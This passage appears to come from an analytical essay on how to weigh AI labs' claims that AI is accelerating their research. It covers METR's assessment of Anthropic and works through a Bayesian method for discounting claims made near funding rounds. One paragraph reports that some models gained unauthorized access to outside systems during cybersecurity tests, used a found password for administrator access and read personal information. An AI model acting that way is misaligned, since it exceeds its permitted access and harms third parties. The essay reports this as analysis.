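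The result depends a good deal on the method. Other reasonable analysis choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were close to 1.3 or 3.

The data may also fit a sudden jump followed by a smaller acceleration. The LessWrong user dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump when Mythos arrived, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate, matched the data quite well. This matters for forecasting because a jump may never happen again. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could have seen a jump and no change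 in the underlying rate. The unreleased models make an unchanged rate much harder to believe, but outsiders can't test them.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. By that estimate, if Anthropic is progressing at twice its old rate, it would be progressing at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, but thought factors other than AI had probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025.

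Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. Helping competitors is the kind of disclosure cost in Verrecchia's model. The redactions suggest that impressing investors wasn't Anthropic's only concern, since it could have let METR publish the strongest evidence just before the listing. Mowshowitz takes METR to be implying that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case than the published evidence. METR was more cautious, and wrote that much of the redacted evidence had multiple plausible interpretations.

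METR wasn't fully independent of Anthropic either. It took no payment, but it used Anthropic's models for free, and one team member had declined a job offer from the company. METR also noted that its willingness to criticize redactions could affect its future access to companies. Midway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. It isn't obvious which way these pressures would bias the estimate. A high number would make Anthropic's technology look valuable, but would also suggest the company had crossed its own safety threshold.

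AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's conclusion was narrower, because benchmarks measure well-specified tasks and METR was uncertain how closely they track broader abilities. The benchmarks are also running out of hard problems. Two weeks after the AP report, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the capabilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure.

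### Whether a doubling fits the staff poll

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling progress requires researchers to work much more than twice as fast. On that view, Anthropic's researchers may not have exaggerated when they estimated a fourfold gain in output, even if the company's progress only doubled. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

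Models improve because labs train them with more computing power and because researchers find better methods. If each contributed half of the old rate of progress, and computing power keeps growing at the same pace, methods have to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double. If methods contributed two-thirds, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast.

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra uses a simple model in which labor and computing power for experiments matter equally:

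rate of improvement in methods ∝ √(research labor × experiment compute).

A lab would need nine times as much research labor to improve methods three times as fast with no extra computing power. Cotra estimates that doubling overall progress requires speeding up labor by four to nine times, allowing for uncertainty about how much of the acceleration comes from AI. She thinks the figure may now be closer to ten, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner.

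Under this model, if the staff poll was right and AI multiplied research labor by four, methods would improve twice as fast and overall progress would be 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast as before. That is close to Anthropic's estimates that autumn, which Mowshowitz puts at at least 1.5 times in one system card and about 1.7 in another. The poll therefore doesn't look badly inflated, although METR's estimate also reflects models that were not available in March.

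The amount of extra labor needed for methods to improve 2.5 times as fast depends heavily on how much labor matters compared with computing power. Cotra weights the two equally, which implies about six times as much labor. Giving labor 70% of the weight implies less than four times as much, and giving it 30% implies about 21 times. Cotra notes that Anthropic staff now informally report a 12-fold speed-up, in line with her estimate of about ten. This agreement is weak support because both figures are rough guesses, and the staff figure is the kind of self-report that METR distrusts.

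Some outsiders seem to have underestimated the acceleration. According to Mowshowitz, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Dismissing Anthropic's June figures as marketing could easily have left someone further from METR's estimate than believing the poll would have.

### An understatement in August

Anthropic published its *Risk Report* (2026) between submitting its draft prospectus and filing publicly. In the public version, the company said that AI had sped up its research significantly, but by less than double. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version that METR read. There, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below a factor of two and thought it was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

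METR calculated that one of the indicators in the private version implied an acceleration of 1.97 times. The public statement that it was less than two was therefore literally true, but a reader could as easily have imagined 1.3. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative.

The number two matters because it is a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that the company meets the threshold if it observes or expects as much progress in one year as it would otherwise see in two. Automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the gain, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. The company's plans for when it meets the threshold include recording critical AI development work, using AI to watch for insider threats, and assessing its models' alignment more systematically.

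A lab in this position has a reason to report 1.9 rather than 2.1, even if investors would prefer the higher number. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but says it is plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking they hadn't.

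The estimate was uncertain, so Anthropic may have cut the sentence because it was too speculative for a public document, rather than to avoid the threshold. Confidentiality is a less convincing explanation, because the sentence might have revealed how fast Anthropic was moving without showing competitors how to speed up.

### A threshold met by expectation

Anthropic had changed its position by the time of the listing. In its original prospectus, on October 26, it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterward. On November 2 it added that this had happened before, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10 it announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed from current models.

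In its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic told prospective buyers that it expected AI to double the pace of its progress. The same document gave a price range of $70 to $78 a share, and the company set the final price eight days later.

The statement is still an odd way to promote a listing. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, though quiet-period rules may have discouraged one. The statement appeared alongside warnings that Anthropic might struggle to see or control what was happening in its own research. METR had also just published its view that the July models might have crossed the threshold. Leaving the statement out of the prospectus would have been legally risky, as with the other warnings there.

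Anthropic wrote in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, that it didn't think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. This is compatible with the later statement, which was about the company's expected rate of progress rather than a single model.

Nobody outside Anthropic can yet judge whether the expectation is reasonable. The company didn't specify which models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when, and METR had to leave the forecasts it saw out of its report. The claim could prove too bold if the next models fall short of expectations. It could also be too cautious, since Cotra reads METR's evidence as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by November.

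### Google's two accounts

Google seemed at first to provide a contrast. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, reported no significant speed-up in the company's own AI progress. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that AI wrote most of Google's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. It adds that Google's internal index of capabilities had risen steadily, and that the company credited Argon's above-trend score to more computing power and organizational investment.

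In an interview published on November 29, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article uses the term to mean AI helping scientists design, train and debug its successors, which is a much weaker claim than AI building them alone.

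Both accounts could be right. AI research tends to get harder as the easy ideas run out, so a lab needs more and more effort to keep improving at the same rate. If AI supplies much of that extra effort, it is a major factor in the lab's progress even though the progress isn't speeding up. Google also released more models between the report and the interview, and they may have helped more than earlier ones. Or Kavukcuoglu's wording in the interview may have been looser than the wording of the formal safety report.

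Google therefore doesn't work well as a control for the labs that were raising money. In October, its report looked like evidence that Anthropic was exaggerating, but by December someone could have cited Google's chief as evidence of the opposite. AI could also have sped up Anthropic's research even if it hadn't sped up Google's at all, because the two companies have different models and ways of working.

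### Errors in both directions

After submitting its draft prospectus, Anthropic gave general readers a code figure that overstated its productivity gain, then gave readers of its risk report a figure that understated its acceleration. A company close to a listing has reasons to do both, because investors may pay more for a lab whose research is speeding up, while regulators and safety evaluators may demand more of it. Neither statement was false, and Anthropic itself warned readers in June that the code figure overstated the gain.

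Averaging the errors across all of a lab's claims could hide this. If a lab overstated half of its claims by 30% and understated the other half by 30%, its average error would be zero, even though every claim was slanted. To detect the slant, a researcher would have to record each claim's audience and whether a higher number would have helped or hurt the lab with that audience.

Far too few claims have been checked to estimate how much labs inflate them on average, too. Suppose labs inflate their claims by 20% on average before a funding round, and individual claims vary around that average with a standard deviation of 50 percentage points. A researcher would need about 50 independently checked claims to have an 80% chance of detecting the inflation. Detecting a 20-point difference in inflation between claims made near a funding round and other claims would take about 100 of each. METR has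 checked one lab's rate of progress in detail, and most of the claims in the dated record are forecasts that nobody can check yet.

The checked claims aren't a random sample. METR could examine Anthropic's data because Anthropic invited it to, and a lab is more likely to do that if it expects its claims to hold up. Anthropic also decided what METR could publish, and withdrew one of the planned checks before METR had reached a conclusion. If other labs open their records only when they expect a favorable result, the checked claims could make the industry look more honest than it is, no matter how many are checked.

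## How much to discount a claim because of its timing

Few claims will ever get a check as thorough as METR's, so readers usually have to decide how far to believe a lab before any outsider has seen its records. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief when new evidence arrives, tells them how:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. The prior odds are the reader's odds before hearing the claim, and the posterior odds are the reader's odds after hearing it. The likelihood ratio is the probability that the lab would make the claim if it were true, divided by the probability that the lab would make it if it were false. A funding round should change how much readers believe a claim only if it changes this ratio.

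### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that a lab's research is going at least twice as fast as it used to, and the lab then announces that it is. If the claim were true, the lab would make it 90% of the time. If it were false, the lab would make it 30% of the time at ordinary times and 60% of the time near a funding round.

Suppose that 30 of 100 labs have doubled their speed, and 27 of those 30 announce it. When no funding round is near, 21 of the other 70 labs make the same claim. Then 27 of the 48 claims are true, and a reader who sees one should raise the probability that the lab has doubled its speed from 0.30 to 0.56. Near a funding round, 42 of the 70 make the claim, so 27 of 69 claims are true and the probability should rise only to 0.39.

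The funding round halves the claim's likelihood ratio, from 3 to 1.5, but the claim is still evidence. It would provide no evidence only if the lab were equally likely to make it whether it was true or false. A reader who learns about the funding round and returns to the initial probability of 0.30 has discounted the claim too much.

Now suppose an independent evaluator examines the lab, using a method that reports a doubling 80% of the time when there was one and 10% of the time when there wasn't, a likelihood ratio of 8. If the evaluator reports a doubling, belief in the claim rises from 0.39 to 0.84. Without the raise it would have risen from 0.56 to 0.91, so after the check the timing makes a difference of only 0.07, down from 0.17.

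Readers can multiply ratios like this only if the pieces of evidence are independent. An evaluator who relies on records the lab selected may repeat the lab's mistakes. A more common error is counting news articles about the same announcement as separate evidence. Someone who treated five such articles as five announcements would raise their probability from 0.30 to 0.76, even after discounting for the funding round.

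The clustering of claims around funding rounds doesn't by itself justify discounting them. Suppose a raise makes a lab twice as likely to claim good news, whether or not it has any. The chance of a claim rises from 45% to 90% if the lab has good news, and from 15% to 30% if it doesn't. Claims would then cluster around raises, but a claim would still be three times as likely when the lab has good news as when it doesn't, so it would be equally strong evidence on any date.

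A reader can discount a claim without deciding whether the lab is lying. Young and de-Wit (2025) point out in *The Bias-and-Expertise Model* that a source can be biased unintentionally, because of its reasoning or the information it relies on. Sincere optimism and deliberate exaggeration both make false claims more common. But a sincerely optimistic lab is probably about as optimistic when it isn't raising money, so sincere optimism justifies the same discount all year, not an extra one around a funding round.

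Nobody has measured these probabilities for a real lab. In the example, increasing the chance of a false claim near a raise from 40% to 80% lowers the final belief from 0.49 to 0.33. The prior matters more. With the same discount, someone who started at 0.10 would end at 0.14, and someone who started at 0.60 would end at 0.69. Much of the argument about timing may be between people who already disagreed about how fast AI was improving.

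### Changing the circumstances

The same rule covers secret raises, fixed dates and silence. The table keeps the prior of 0.30 and the invented probabilities.

| What the reader observes | Probability if research is twice as fast | Probability if it isn't | Likelihood ratio | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim, no raise | 90% | 30% | 3 | 0.56 |
| Claim, known raise | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 0.39 |
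| Claim, even odds of a secret raise | 90% | 45% | 2 | 0.46 |
| Claim on a date fixed in advance, known raise | 90% | 40% | 2.25 | 0.49 |
| Silence, no raise | 10% | 70% | 1/7 | 0.06 |
| Silence, known raise | 10% | 40% | 1/4 | 0.10 |

If a lab is raising money almost constantly, as Anthropic was before its listing, the second row applies all year, so a claim made a week before a funding announcement deserves no more suspicion than one made at any other time.

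A lab that fixes the date of a claim in advance can't mislead people by speaking only when it helps. It can still exaggerate on the day, so the table lowers the probability of a false claim only to 40%, not to the ordinary 30%. OpenAI's deadline for its research intern fits this row, although a public deadline creates its own pressure to declare success. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes rules on the timing of the company's risk reports, on redactions and on external review. Such a schedule helps more if the lab also commits to reporting the same measures each time.

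A lab's silence is also evidence about its progress, but the strength of that evidence near a raise depends on how likely a lab with real progress is to announce it. In the table, silence lowers belief less near a raise, because fewer of the slower labs stay silent then. But a raise might also make a lab with real progress almost certain to announce it. If that probability rose to 99%, silence near a raise would reduce belief in the lab's progress to 0.01. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, expect organizations to share strong results on research tests for marketing and recruiting, and think they may leave out weak ones. That makes silence a bad sign in ordinary times, but not during a quiet period.

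A claim that hurts the speaker deserves extra weight, and Young and de‐Wit's model can show how much. They built it for political sources but suggest that it might also apply to advertising and financial negotiations. In the model, a biased source says whatever suits it, an impartial expert tells the truth, and an impartial non-expert guesses at random. Let b be the probability that the source is biased and e the probability that it is an expert. A claim that suits the source then has a likelihood ratio of

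[b + (1 − b)(1 + e)/2] / [b + (1 − b)(1 − e)/2].

When a source makes a claim against its own interest, the likelihood ratio in favor of the claim is (1 + e)/(1 − e). The term b drops out because a biased source would never make such a claim. If b is 0.5 and e is 0.9, an admission has a ratio of 19, compared with about 1.9 for a boast.

It is hard to know which claims hurt the lab that makes them. An investor might have taken Anthropic's August statement that its research had less than doubled in speed as a modest admission. To a reader concerned with safety, it was closer to a boast, because it meant the company was below its own threshold.

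### What should shrink the discount

Some features of a claim make it harder for a lab to say something false when it most wants to. For claims made near a funding round, these features are, roughly from most to least reassuring, outside access, measures defined in advance, legal liability, a published method, and consistency across audiences.

Outside access comes first because it can let readers rely on someone other than the lab. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that outsiders are right to distrust companies "checking their own homework". They propose four levels of assurance. Current practice reaches the lowest level at most, and auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest. They also warn that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments.

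That influence can matter a great deal. Suppose the lab in the example secretly hires three independent evaluators and publishes one favorable report. The chance that at least one of them reports a doubling is 99% if the doubling is real and 27% if it isn't. The ratio falls from 8 to 3.7, and belief in the doubling rises to 0.70 instead of 0.84. If the lab could hire only one evaluator, its ability to suppress an unfavorable report wouldn't make a favorable one weaker evidence, but the absence of any report would look worse. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard terms that stop companies from shopping for favorable auditors. They also note that a finding can become misleading within days or weeks as systems change, so an old audit may provide little evidence about a claim based on a newer model.

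Defining measures in advance prevents a similar selection. Suppose a lab tracks ten independent measures, each with a 60% chance of looking impressive if research speed has doubled and a 10% chance if it hasn't. If the lab names one measure beforehand and it looks impressive, the ratio is 6 and belief rises from 0.30 to 0.72. If the lab waits and publishes whichever looks best, at least one will look impressive 65% of the time even without a doubling. The ratio is then about 1.5, and belief rises only to 0.40. Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures, including the number of researchers, how they spend their time, and computing costs as a share of research spending. They recommend using several together, which would make it harder to hide a bad result.

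Legal liability can reverse the effect of timing. A blog post just before a listing may be less reliable than usual, but a factual statement in the prospectus may be more reliable because buyers can sue over it. If liability reduced the probability that a lab would make the claim when it was false to 20%, the ratio would be 4.5 and belief would rise to 0.66, more than after an ordinary claim with no raise. The effect is strongest for figures that could be proved wrong in court. *Anthropic Flags RSI Threshold Nearing in S-1A* (Hunt, 2026) notes that Anthropic did not give the specific evidence behind the warning in its amended prospectus that it might soon reach its safety threshold.

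A published method lets readers replace a broad claim with the narrower one that the evidence supports, though it does less to prevent exaggeration. Outsiders can discuss how excluding uncertain tasks affects OpenAI's success rates only because the company disclosed the exclusion, and they still can't recalculate the rates without the data.

Consistency across audiences is the weakest reassurance, since a lab can easily repeat an exaggeration to everyone. It is better evidence when the lab has reason to tell the audiences different things, as with investors and regulators. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments set up confidential reporting, perhaps publishing only industry-wide totals. Labs would have less reason to inflate a figure that investors couldn't see, though they might understate it to avoid regulation.

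### Warnings that attract money

By the logic of Young and de‐Wit's model, a lab's warning that its own technology is dangerous could deserve a lot of weight only if a lab trying to impress investors would never issue one. But some investors evidently find the danger attractive. In June 2026 The Information reported that Recursive Superintelligence had raised $650 million and Inherent $50 million to pursue recursive self-improvement, which Anthropic had just warned could lead to people losing control of AI.

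Ingram (2026) reports in *Things to think about as Anthropic stock goes up and/or down* that investors ordered close to $500 billion of Anthropic's shares after its prospectus warned of existential risks. He adds that experienced investors order more than they want because they expect to receive only part of their order. The orders don't show that the warnings attracted anyone, since investors may have bought in spite of them. But the warnings clearly didn't prevent Anthropic's listing, so they are weaker evidence of candor than an admission that drove buyers away would be.

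A warning can also suggest a remedy, which often involves the company that issued the warning. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's warning over AI self-improvement has a hidden message* emphasized that accelerating AI development requires more computing power, which costs money. Ortutay observed that Anthropic presented its listing as a step toward reducing the risks of AI. A pause could also help a leading company by keeping its rivals from catching up. *What does “recursive self-improvement” mean for the technology?* raises this suspicion about Anthropic, but concludes that the company's leaders "seem sincere" because they have worried about uncontrolled AI for years. They could be sincere and still benefit, so their sincerity can't settle how strong the warning is as evidence.

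Admissions about specific incidents are more plainly against a lab's interest. Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that four of its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests, according to Mills. One model found a password, used it to gain administrator access, and then accessed someone's personal information. An incident like this could bring lawsuits and worry customers. But as with the prospectus's other warnings, leaving it out would also have been legally risky.

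Employees' warnings are different again, because employees don't speak for the company. Semafor reported in September that an Anthropic researcher had quit, warning that frontier labs were "gambling with our lives", and that a colleague had put the odds of human extinction from AI at more than 10%. The website The State of AI argued that no bank managing the listing would want such headlines just before it, which is a good reason to doubt that Anthropic arranged the warnings. But they are evidence of what two employees feared, and reveal little about how fast the company's research was progressing.

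### Whom to believe

A lab's incentive to be optimistic doesn't make its optimistic forecasts false, but some people think it makes the lab's statements about progress nearly useless. Axios' *AI's promised nirvana is always a few years off* described "a few years" as a convenient forecast, close enough to excite people and distant enough that most will have forgotten it by then. It added that companies define human-level AI differently, which gives them room to declare success. The article's examples of what AI couldn't do, such as reliably counting the letters in a long word, have dated badly.

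*The Trillion-Dollar Pause* makes a related argument, that Anthropic weakened its safety commitments in steps and that each step came at a higher valuation. The weakening matters to how much readers should trust the company's promises, but the valuations add almost no evidence because Anthropic's valuation rose with every round. Anything the company did in stages, including strengthening its commitments, would have come at higher and higher valuations.

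A lab's motives are relevant when readers can't see its data, because they are relying on its word. If the lab publishes the data, readers should examine them, whoever released them. Critics who raise a lab's motives are sometimes accused of attacking the speaker instead of the argument, which older textbooks on reasoning treat as a fallacy. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* describes more recent work that treats facts about a source as legitimate evidence in many situations.

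Others give the labs more credit because insiders know the most. *A method for evaluating cognitively informed micro-targeted campaign strategies* separates a source's expertise, its ability to give accurate information, from its trustworthiness, its intention to do so. Each camp emphasizes one of these. Young and de‐Wit's model, which uses bias in place of trustworthiness, shows that estimating the probability of bias would settle the disagreement. Suppose an insider has a 90% chance of being an expert and an impartial outsider has a 50% chance. The outsider's claim has a likelihood ratio of 3. The insider's favorable claim is better evidence than the outsider's only if the insider's probability of bias is below 29%.

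Insiders have the greatest advantage over outsiders on usage figures, because only they can see the logs. They have also seen unreleased models, but they still have to guess what AI will do by 2028, and their incentive to exaggerate is at least as strong there.

Leo Fan's advice to "price the disclosure, not the press release" means trusting whichever document carries a penalty for falsehood, instead of choosing between critics and insiders. This is sensible for someone deciding whether to buy shares in a listing, because they can wait for the prospectus. Policymakers who read Anthropic's June essay would have had to wait almost five months, and most private labs publish no prospectus. The essay also contained details that a prospectus might leave out, such as how Anthropic's models performed when researchers had already chosen well. Fan's rule is therefore better as advice to give filings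 more weight than as a reason to ignore everything else.

### The same belief, different decisions

Two people who agree on a probability can reasonably make opposite decisions, because they lose different amounts if they are wrong. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a lab is worth $2 trillion if its research has doubled in speed and $1 trillion if it hasn't, and that investors can buy shares at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Buying is worthwhile only if the probability of a doubling is above 0.5. An investor who hears the claim in ordinary times, and so puts the probability at 0.56, should buy, while one who hears it near a raise, and so puts it at 0.39, should not.

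A regulator should take a precaution if the probability that it is needed exceeds its cost divided by the harm it would prevent. Suppose placing outside evaluators inside the lab costs $1 billion and prevents $10 billion of harm if research has doubled in speed, but prevents none otherwise. The regulator should require them if the probability of a doubling is above 0.1, so the original 0.30 was already enough and the discount makes no difference. If a temporary halt to training would prevent the same harm but cost $6 billion, the probability would have to be above 0.6. The 0.84 that follows a favorable check would be enough, but 0.39 and 0.56 are too low.

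A check is worth having when its result could change a decision. If the evaluator in the earlier example found no doubling, belief in the claim would fall from 0.39 to 0.13, and the regulator would reject the halt but still require the outside evaluators. The result could therefore change the decision about halting training, but a regulator considering only whether to require outside evaluators wouldn't need to wait for it.

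Investors and regulators also care about different consequences of the same fact. If every lab's research doubled in speed, an investor in one lab might gain little, because that lab wouldn't necessarily gain on its rivals, but a regulator would have more to worry about. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst wanted the prospectus to reveal how much of the company's computing capacity for 2027 and 2028 was under contract, how much was under construction, and what would happen if it arrived late. Computing capacity affects sales even if automated research works exactly as claimed, but a regulator couldn't learn from those disclosures whether anyone can control that research.

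Shareholders can lose only what they paid, while an accident could harm people who own no shares. Nolan quotes Anthropic's warning that after a catastrophic AI incident, even "the insurance industry in the aggregate" might lack the capacity to cover the harm. An investor could therefore accept a risk that a regulator shouldn't, even if both thought it equally likely.

Regulation can also affect the investment. In TheStreet's June article, the security engineer Jialiang Chang suggested that investors model cases in which a lab has to pause or stop. Suppose that if research has doubled in speed, there is a 20% chance that a government halts the lab and reduces its value to $0.5 trillion. The lab's average value after a doubling falls from $2 trillion to $1.7 trillion, and the investor now needs the probability of a doubling to be at least 0.71 to buy. Stronger evidence of a doubling would also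 make a halt more likely, so past some point it might not make the shares more attractive.

Labs haven't said what anyone should do in response to most of their automation figures. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that Anthropic and OpenAI both publish such metrics, but that neither has proposed levels at which they would trigger limits. Anthropic's policy has a threshold for the overall pace of progress, but not for the share of code Claude writes or for engineers' output. The paper adds that none of the published metrics shows whether staff understand what they are building. A regulator who believed all of these figures still might not know whether staff could recognize a dangerous mistake.
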